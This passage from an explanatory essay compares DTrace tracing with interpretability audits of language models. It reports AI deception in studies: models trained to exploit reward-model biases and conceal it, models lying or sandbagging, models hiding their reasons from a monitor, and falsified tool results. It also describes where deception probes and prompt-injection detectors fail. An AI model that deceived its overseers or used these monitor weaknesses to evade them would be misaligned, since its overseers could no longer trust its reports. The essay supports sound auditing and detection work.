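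Some of the missing features were intelligible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its counterpart in the second dictionary pointed in a nearly unrelated direction and had a vague description about characters inside longer words. So two auditors who each trained a dictionary could work from different lists of concepts even if neither made a mistake.

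The result depends partly on design. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high agreement used smaller dictionaries and an older design with the simple sum penalty. That design was also more stable in their own tests. Larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds, which weakens the hope that scale will eventually produce the complete list of features.

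Dictionary size causes another problem, called feature splitting. A single feature in a small dictionary may become several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. An auditor who counted a feature for "deleting files" might find separate features for temporary files, database tables and old branches of code, and would have to decide which to count.

In feature absorption, a general feature stays on the list but fails to respond where it should. Paulo and Belrose give the example of one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". When the text contains "lion", the general feature may stay at zero. The penalty encourages this because it is smaller when one feature covers both the animal and its first letter than when two features are active. The general feature's description can look accurate on most examples, while a count based on the feature omits every occurrence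 of "lion". The corresponding error in DTrace would be a probe on `write` that never fired for one program.

Gerasimov and colleagues answer that unstable features matter less than their number suggests. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries, though most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. This average is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but GPT-2 is small and the test looked only at decoder directions.

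The researchers then removed features of each type and measured the effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more harm to both. Many unstable features responded to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3 percent for stable ones.

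The unstable features also had more in common across dictionaries than one-to-one matching could detect. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in each dictionary, but each dictionary divided that region differently. This suggests that the dictionaries differ more in how they divide the region than in what they capture of the model's representations.

Auditors can train several dictionaries and rely on the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from such features without losing explained variance. But stable features are active more often, on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 percent for unstable ones. Audits often concern rare behaviour, where a dictionary is least likely to be reproducible.

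### A model with a hidden objective

A dictionary can be useful without being unique. In 2025 Anthropic created an exercise that can test this usefulness directly. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and auditors tried to discover it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its objective.

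The first stage of training included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor might quickly notice the chocolate in recipes, but to win, the auditor had to find the common cause, which was that the model was exploiting what it had learned about errors in reward models.

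Human researchers tried the exercise first. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a second round with AI agents as auditors. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, including a sparse autoencoder. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. They concluded that using interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to finding the objective.

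According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The autoencoder may have served largely as another way to search the training data. In their own version of the exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on general text. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models, and it did not reliably help the agents.

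Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested a wider range of cases. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. Sparse autoencoders gave it little benefit on any type of model. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0 percent without any access to activations. It used another language model to write many different text openings for the audited model to continue. The agent was fairly weak, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored useful evidence or could not separate it from noise. A stronger agent might therefore benefit more from sparse autoencoders than these figures suggest.

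### Attribution graphs and call stacks

The engineers learned what the memory on the slow server in Colorado was for by reading a stack trace, in which each function had called the next. A list of active features has no such order. An attribution graph is meant to supply it by estimating how much each feature contributed to later features and to the model's output.

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, introduced the method. It uses a replacement model, in which a network of sparse features called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the original model's feed-forward blocks. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, calculates the direct effect of each active feature and input token on every other feature and on the scores for the next token. The resulting graph also contains error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and have no counterpart in kernel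 stack traces.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a related kind of graph in a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. From the text alone, an auditor could not tell whether Claude had misread the tool's output or disregarded it. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude processed the question. It affected Claude's answer more than the feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output. Claude had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool and then used its own result.

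A stack trace comes from return addresses that the processor stored as the functions ran. An attribution graph is an estimate, and when it is made with a replacement model, it estimates the computation of that substitute. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's for only half of the prompts. The original method also took the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of that pattern to the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

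An auditor can test a graph by intervening in the model. The open-source program can change a feature's value and show how the output changes. If the "ends in 91" feature determined the answer, suppressing it should make 492 more likely.

### Activations described in ordinary language

Some newer methods do without a dictionary and have a language model describe activations in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models, called oracles, that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only ten hours on one high-end GPU. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model was being deceptive, the oracle may produce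 a plausible story about deception that has little to do with the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation without needing a question about it. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer writes a short description of one activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, so the description serves the same role as the list of features in a sparse autoencoder. For three Claude models, the reconstructor recovered between 60 and 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

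The reward does not require the description to be readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer's output turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely avoided this by first training the verbalizer on ordinary summaries.

The method has produced useful leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, often before the prompt contained an obvious clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that in the hidden-objective exercise, agents with an NLA but no access to training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for agents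 with other tools. Some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study.

### How far the descriptions are true

NLA descriptions also contain invented details. One, for a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. An auditor can catch such errors by checking the prompt, but has no similar check for statements about the model's purpose or suspicions, which are usually what the auditor wants to know about.

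*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. If a description gives the right topic but adds a false account of what the model is doing, the reconstruction score changes only as much as the added words change the rebuilt activation. An intervention is a stricter test, because a false account of the model's purpose will usually predict the wrong behaviour.

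Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured the problem on a publicly available NLA by reversing each of 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions and checking whether the reconstruction got noticeably worse. It did for about 2 percent of them. That figure is a minimum, since the method also missed many claims that probably mattered. Still, the reconstruction score depended mainly on the general topic of the text.

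*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. In 320 comparisons, the true description of an activation always gave a better reconstruction than a description of some other activation. But it gave a better reconstruction than versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. The reconstruction score can therefore match a description to its activation while doing little to reveal false claims in the description.

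Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a weak signal of accuracy, in that removing true claims from the descriptions damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones. They also found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means.

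It is unclear whether more training makes invented details more common. Their rate stayed roughly level in the Claude models, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful. Chen proposed a different reward that slowed the increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), another language model penalised false claims during a short final stage of training, which made the descriptions more accurate. Applying the penalty throughout training made them vague.

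### What the text already shows

An auditor normally has the conversation as well as the activations, so a description of the activations is worth producing only if it adds something. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods on factual questions, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input, and compared the results with those of the same language model given only the text.

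| Model | Text alone | LIT (trained to read activations) | Patchscopes (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The figures are shares of correct answers. On average, reading activations never scored higher than reading the text. Li and colleagues also recovered much of the input text from the activations. A verbalizer could therefore do well by reconstructing the text and then answering from its own knowledge, without describing anything else about the audited model.

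In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked why a model had behaved as it did, which is closer to an auditor's question. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed a short function named `randomNum`, with parameters called `max` and `min`, in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it did so in only one of 30. They collected many such experiments and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. None of the interpretability tools tested (activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders) improved on the predictions it made from the conversation alone.

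The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. Of the edits that changed behaviour, only 0.6 percent had an NLA output containing an explicit statement that one caused the other. The same would probably be true for the agent that deleted files, where a description might include cleanup and old notes without showing which of them led to the command. Rerunning an edited request is still the more direct test, and a complete investigation of this kind cost Karvonen and colleagues only one or two dollars.

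Bazzani and Mossing found a case in which descriptions did add something. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period and the essayist's native language. For nearly all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations evidently held information that Qwen did not use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, did much better than Qwen. An auditor of a small model can therefore have a stronger model read the text, but this isn't possible when the audited model is itself the strongest available.

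Text is least helpful when a model conceals something, and the descriptions may be more useful in those cases. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of those passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

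Anthropic has used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. The NLA descriptions contained such signs for 26 percent of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but for less than 1 percent of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the measure fell when they made test prompts more realistic. They caution that it is useful for comparing conditions but does not give an absolute rate. A company could perhaps use a similar measure to learn whether signs of deception were more common this week than last, but not to learn how many answers were deceptive.

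Checking every conversation this way would also take a great deal of computation. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer of a thousand-token conversation takes about half a million tokens. A linear classifier trained for a single question needs only 4,096 multiplications to score an activation with 4,096 entries.

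## Trained classifiers in place of exact conditions

The D script for deleted files prints a line only if `errno == 0`. This condition is exact, so 90 printed lines mean 90 successful deletions. An auditor who wants to record only deceptive answers, or only requests for help with a cyberattack, has to train an activation probe to serve as the condition.

### Fitting the condition to examples

Training starts with texts that people or other models have labelled, for instance as harmful or harmless. The auditor runs each text through the audited model and saves the activations at one layer, often near the middle. The simplest classifier, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of an activation *x* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total *s* into a number between 0 and 1:

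$$s = w \cdot x + b \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is −ln *p* for a harmful example and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. The penalty for a harmful example is 0.11 if the probe gives it a *p* of 0.9 and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes affect the weights most. For an activation with 4,096 entries, training has to find only 4,097 numbers, and a few thousand examples can be enough. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 examples to train their Gemini probes, most of which were more complicated than this one.

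The auditor then sets a threshold using examples held out from training. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. Any threshold leaves some borderline cases, where a rounding difference can change the verdict. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that the false positive rate at a given threshold can also shift when the model changes.

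The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because the probe will use any difference between the two groups. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes that look for hidden instructions in the text an agent reads, like the one on the web page in AgentSight's staged attack. Probes trained on standard data flagged a median of 80 percent of clean versions of the attacked texts, and 98 percent of harmless texts that resembled attacks. They had evidently learned to recognize the sort of conversation that tends to contain an attack. When the researchers added such harmless texts to the training data, the figures fell to 17 and 11 percent, and the probes still caught nearly all plain-text attacks.

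### From token scores to one verdict

A probe produces a score for every token, but an auditor usually wants one verdict per request, so the scores have to be combined, or pooled. For a request of *n* tokens with scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the simplest method is the mean:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

A moving average gives recent tokens more weight. It starts at $E_0 = 0$, and the request's final score is the highest value it reaches:

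$$E_j = \alpha\, s_j + (1-\alpha)\,E_{j-1} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \max_j E_j$$

Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so each new token counts for half. In an attention probe, the weight of each token depends on the token itself. The probe learns two sets of weights. One produces the token's score $v_j$, and the other produces a number $a_j$ for how much attention the token deserves:

$$\text{attention} = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}\, v_j}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}}$$

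Maximum pooling takes the highest score and ignores the rest:

$$\text{maximum} = \max_{j} v_j$$

In the Gemini study, the attention and maximum probes first pass each activation through a small neural network. They also have several heads, each with its own weights, and add the heads' results.

DTrace aggregates data only where partial results can be combined into the correct overall result. This works for the maximum, but not for the mean if the server keeps only each part's mean. Suppose the first part of a prompt has two tokens with scores of 1 and 3, and the second part has one token with a score of 8. The means of the parts are 2 and 8, which average to 5, but the mean of all three scores is 4. If the server keeps each part's sum and token count instead, it can calculate the correct mean as (4 + 8)/(2 + 1) = 4.

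Attention pooling passes in the same way, because its numerator and denominator are both sums. It might seem to require a fresh calculation over the whole text whenever the model generates a token. Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. If *A* is the current result for one head and *Z* is the current denominator, a new token with attention number *a* and score *v* changes them to

$$Z' = Z + e^{a} \qquad\qquad A' = A + \frac{e^{a}}{Z'}\,(v - A)$$

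The server can then discard the token's activation. In practice it stores the logarithm of *Z*, because *Z* can grow too large for the computer's number format.

The moving average fails DTrace's test because it depends on the order of the tokens. If a prompt is split in two, the average at the start of the second part depends on its value at the end of the first, and this can change which token gives the highest value. A server that receives the tokens in order can still calculate the highest value by storing only two numbers, the current average and the highest so far. The failure matters only when different GPUs process parts of one prompt at the same time.

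### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because many legitimate requests look similar. A student may ask how a famous data breach worked, and a programmer may ask for a review of insecure code.

They trained mainly on short prompts and used no long ones, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. They set thresholds on a second group of prompts and measured errors on a third, and no prompt appeared in more than one group. They deliberately made the test data different from the training data. The ordinary harmless prompts for training came from one Google product and those for testing from another. The test also included long prompts, made by inserting a harmful or harmless request before, after or between large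 collections of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The researchers chose a threshold by minimising a weighted average of the error rates on the second group. The weights were 50 for flagging an ordinary harmless prompt, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a harmless question about security, so one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the second group.

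| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Maximum probe with 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
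| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The probes differed little on short attacks, but on long ones the mean linear probe missed 99 percent, the plain attention probe missed 88 percent, and the probe the researchers selected for further work missed 3 percent.

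The cause is dilution. Suppose a harmful request has ten tokens with a score of 4 each, every other token in the prompt scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a pooled score above 0. Suppose also that the attention probe gives each harmful token 150 times the weight of any other. The pooled score then depends on the length of the prompt:

| Pooling | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
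|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 4.0 | 2.0 | −0.99 |
| Moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The mean misses the harmful request in a 1,000-token prompt. The attention probe detects it at that length but misses it in the longest prompt, where 999,990 harmless tokens together outweigh the ten harmful ones, even though each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one.

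Maximum pooling has the opposite weakness. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and the scores are independent, a million-token prompt has a 63 percent chance of a false alarm. This probably explains why the maximum probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts.

As a compromise, the selected probe calculates an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Distant tokens can't dilute a harmful request's score, and a single odd token has less effect because it is averaged with its neighbours. An attention probe also trained on long prompts worked slightly better, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

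The thresholds depend on a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the same type of probe flagged 0.2 percent of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7 percent, but it missed 16.7 percent of short attacks instead of 8.6 percent. Two auditors with the same activations could therefore report different numbers of attacks. An audit report that uses a probe should state the threshold and how the auditor chose it.

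### Cost and cascades

A language model can also act as the classifier, by reading the prompt and answering a question about it. Running this second model on every request takes far more computation than a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for a model with 46 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe that reads all the layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

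Kramár and colleagues likewise put the cost of their selected probe at less than a ten-thousandth of that of the language-model classifiers. They also describe the probe as more accurate, but their main results do not support this, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lower weighted error. Elsewhere they call the two comparable, which is the safer reading given their wide error margins. The probe and Flash also make different mistakes. Flash wrongly flagged 14 percent of single harmless questions about security, while the probe flagged 7 percent.

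A cascade combines the probe and the language model. The probe scores every request, treats those below a lower threshold as harmless and those above a higher one as harmful, and passes the rest to the language model. The lowest error came from a cascade that deferred about 8 percent of cases to Flash, although an appendix gives about 3 percent for the same setting. A cascade could have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but here too the error margins overlap.

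An auditor can use the same arrangement on stored data. The probe reduces ten million requests to a manageable number, and a slower method examines those. DTrace's users similarly count events first, with little overhead, and then collect stack traces only for the suspicious ones. Unlike a D predicate, which keeps every event that meets its condition, a probe will discard some harmful requests even at its lower threshold, so the slower method never examines them.

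### Classifiers in live services

The Gemini study informed Google's live probes, but its error rates come from stored prompts, and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 with newer models. Figures from real traffic are available for Claude. Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade that screens for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every layer while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation. The final score weights the probe's score at 55 percent and the second classifier's at 45 percent.

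The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but each training conversation has only one label. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a *p* of 0.5 for the shared paragraph, because half of its copies have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the penalty at token *t* a weight of

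$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_t$ is the average score of the latest 16 tokens. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can score the shared paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight. When the model is in service, a moving average replaces the 16-token average because it requires storing only one number.

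For a month from 1 December 2025, the researchers ran the cascade on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where verdicts normally do not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent as the refusal rate on harmless queries, though the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference is small because nearly all queries are harmless, so even if every flag was a mistake, the false positive rate would be about 0.05 percent.

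The probe alone would have been a poor basis for refusing requests or for an auditor's count, because if few of the requests were harmful, nearly all of the 5.5 percent it flagged were false alarms. The second classifier removed more than 99 percent of them. Adding the probe's score to the second classifier's also helped more than combining two text classifiers, because the probe's errors overlapped less with a text classifier's. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running a large model, compared with 23.7 percent for its predecessor.

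A company that blocks requests may deliberately accept more false alarms than an auditor would. In its account of the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic does not say whether they are activation probes, but it describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that they block anyway. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An auditor who counted every blocked request as an attempted attack would overstate the number of attacks by an amount that depends on the margin.

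Attackers who adapt to such classifiers still defeat them some of the time.

### Probes for deception

A deception probe has to detect something about the model itself, not about the user's request. The method that later researchers have tested most often comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supply a simple factual statement in place of its own answer. The statement is the same in both cases, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction came before it. The training leaves out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true.

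According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes on Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, and tested them in situations unlike the training data, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The AUROC was above 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They also reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1 percent. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

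Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The average AUROC was 0.689. The probe had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.984 in a game where the model was instructed to lie, but only 0.374 when the model was under pressure to misstate facts it knew. An AUROC below 0.5 means that honest answers tended to score higher than deceptive ones. Part of the decline may be due to the smaller model, but the wording of the training instructions explained 71 percent of the variation among 2,000 probes. Choosing the best wording for each set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers could do this only because they already had the results.

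One explanation is that the probes detect something that merely accompanies deception in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. It compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, (13), with a false answer in the right ones, [11]. Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate the false answer as more truthful. The probe closest to the method above had an AUROC of 0.170. It had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which in most training data goes together with telling the truth.

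Better training data removed much of the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe on data that included cases where the model was told to give the wrong answer, so that following instructions no longer always meant answering truthfully. The probe separated the bracketed answers perfectly. On models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, it reached an AUROC of 0.976 even when the true and false answers followed the same instruction. But they designed the training data with these particular confusions in mind, and they expect that others remain.

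Most of these tests use models that receive an instruction or an incentive to lie. An auditor may be more concerned about a model that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues created 13 such models, some of which believed that the user was female, used feminine French word endings to match, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. For the detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning, median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) was between 0.81 and 0.85 for instructed lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 for the 13 trained models. Guessing would score 0.50. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed.

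Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results with more varied data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model's last answer contradicted something stated earlier. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens together. To check an agent, they insert a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In one set of tests, the probe detected when an agent was working on a hidden task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

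They also tested two models that denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying, and the text gave no clue to which. The probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a lie that the text does not. It also contradicts the impression from Cooney and colleagues' results that probes fail on trained liars. But the agents with hidden tasks were following instructions, and Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most of their training data is artificial. They do not report how often the probe raises false alarms in a live service.

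Labelling the training examples is also difficult. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that learned to summarise loan applications in a way that favoured certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing that way, and its behaviour would look the same in either case. An auditor has to decide which it was before using the case as a training example, and a probe trained on the wrong label will repeat the mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training their probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. A count based on such a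 probe would measure those statements rather than attempts to deceive.

### Ninety hits and ten thousand false alarms

A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful count, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and an audit of rare events can use only the strictest ones. In one test from *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, it detected 56.8 percent of the conversations with falsified results. At 1 percent, it detected only 18.9 percent.

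Suppose a service receives 10 million requests in a week, and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Of roughly 10,090 flagged requests, 90 are harmful, or fewer than one in a hundred. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless request in a thousand, but there are so many harmless requests that false positives far outnumber correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.1 percent to about 0.0009 percent.

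A flag like this is a reason to examine the request, but it can't justify accusing the user who sent it or suspending the account. A person spending one minute on each flagged request would need about 168 hours to read them all and find the 90 harmful ones, and would still miss the ten that the classifier didn't flag.

Counting is less demanding, because an auditor can correct a total without knowing which flags are right. If *N* is the number of requests, *F* the number of flags, *c* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and *f* its false positive rate, the estimated number of harmful requests is

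$$T = \frac{F - fN}{c - f}$$

Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million requests are harmful. The classifier then flags 90,000 of them and 9,900 harmless ones, for a total of 99,900. The formula gives (99,900 − 10,000) / 0.899 = 100,000. About nine in ten individual flags are also correct in this case.

With only 100 harmful requests, the correction fails in practice. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 from week to week by chance alone, which is more than the 90 hits. A small error in *f* adds an even larger error. If the true false positive rate is 0.11 percent instead of 0.10, the classifier produces 1,000 extra flags, which raise the estimate by about 1,100 harmful requests. Measuring a rate of 0.1 percent to within about a tenth of its value takes around 100,000 harmless examples, about three times the 33,132 ordinary short prompts in the Gemini test. Those examples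 also have to resemble the week's real traffic.

Whether a company can use a probe to measure how often its model was deceptive last week therefore depends on how common deception is. If the probe flagged 3 percent of honest answers, as it did with the honest denials in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test, 10 million honest answers would produce 300,000 flags. The company could notice if the number of flags doubled while the traffic, model and threshold stayed the same, but it could not use that number to show that a few hundred deceptive answers had occurred. Reading a random sample of the flagged answers would help with harmful requests, because a person can usually judge those from the text. For deceptive answers, the auditor would often need evidence from outside the answer, such as a tool's output that contradicts it or the host's record of what the agent did.

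## Whether a probe survives a software or model update

An activation probe may not work after the model it was trained on changes. Models in service change often, because operators fine-tune them (train them further on new examples), quantise them (store the weights in fewer bits to save memory) or replace them with successors. A company can compare a probe's flags from one week to the next only if the model stayed the same.

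A kernel update can break tracing probes, because functions disappear, merge and change their arguments from one version to the next. DTrace's designers gave the D compiler a way to warn users about this risk.

### DTrace's stability labels

Everything a D script can refer to has a label with three parts, which Oracle's *Solaris Dynamic Tracing Guide* writes in a fixed order:

name stability / data stability / dependency class

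Name stability indicates how likely the name is to keep working in later releases. Data stability covers the format and meaning of whatever the name gives access to. The dependency class describes how widely the item is available, from Common (every Solaris system) down through ISA (processors with the same instruction set) to Unknown. Both kinds of stability use the same scale of eight levels, of which four matter most here:

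| Level | What the vendor promises |
|---|---|
| Private | nothing, since the item is an internal detail that may change even in a minor release |
| Unstable | early access, with no promise of compatibility between minor releases |
| Evolving | reasonable efforts at compatibility, and release notes on any change that breaks it |
| Stable | an attempt to avoid incompatible changes, and to give notice before withdrawing support |

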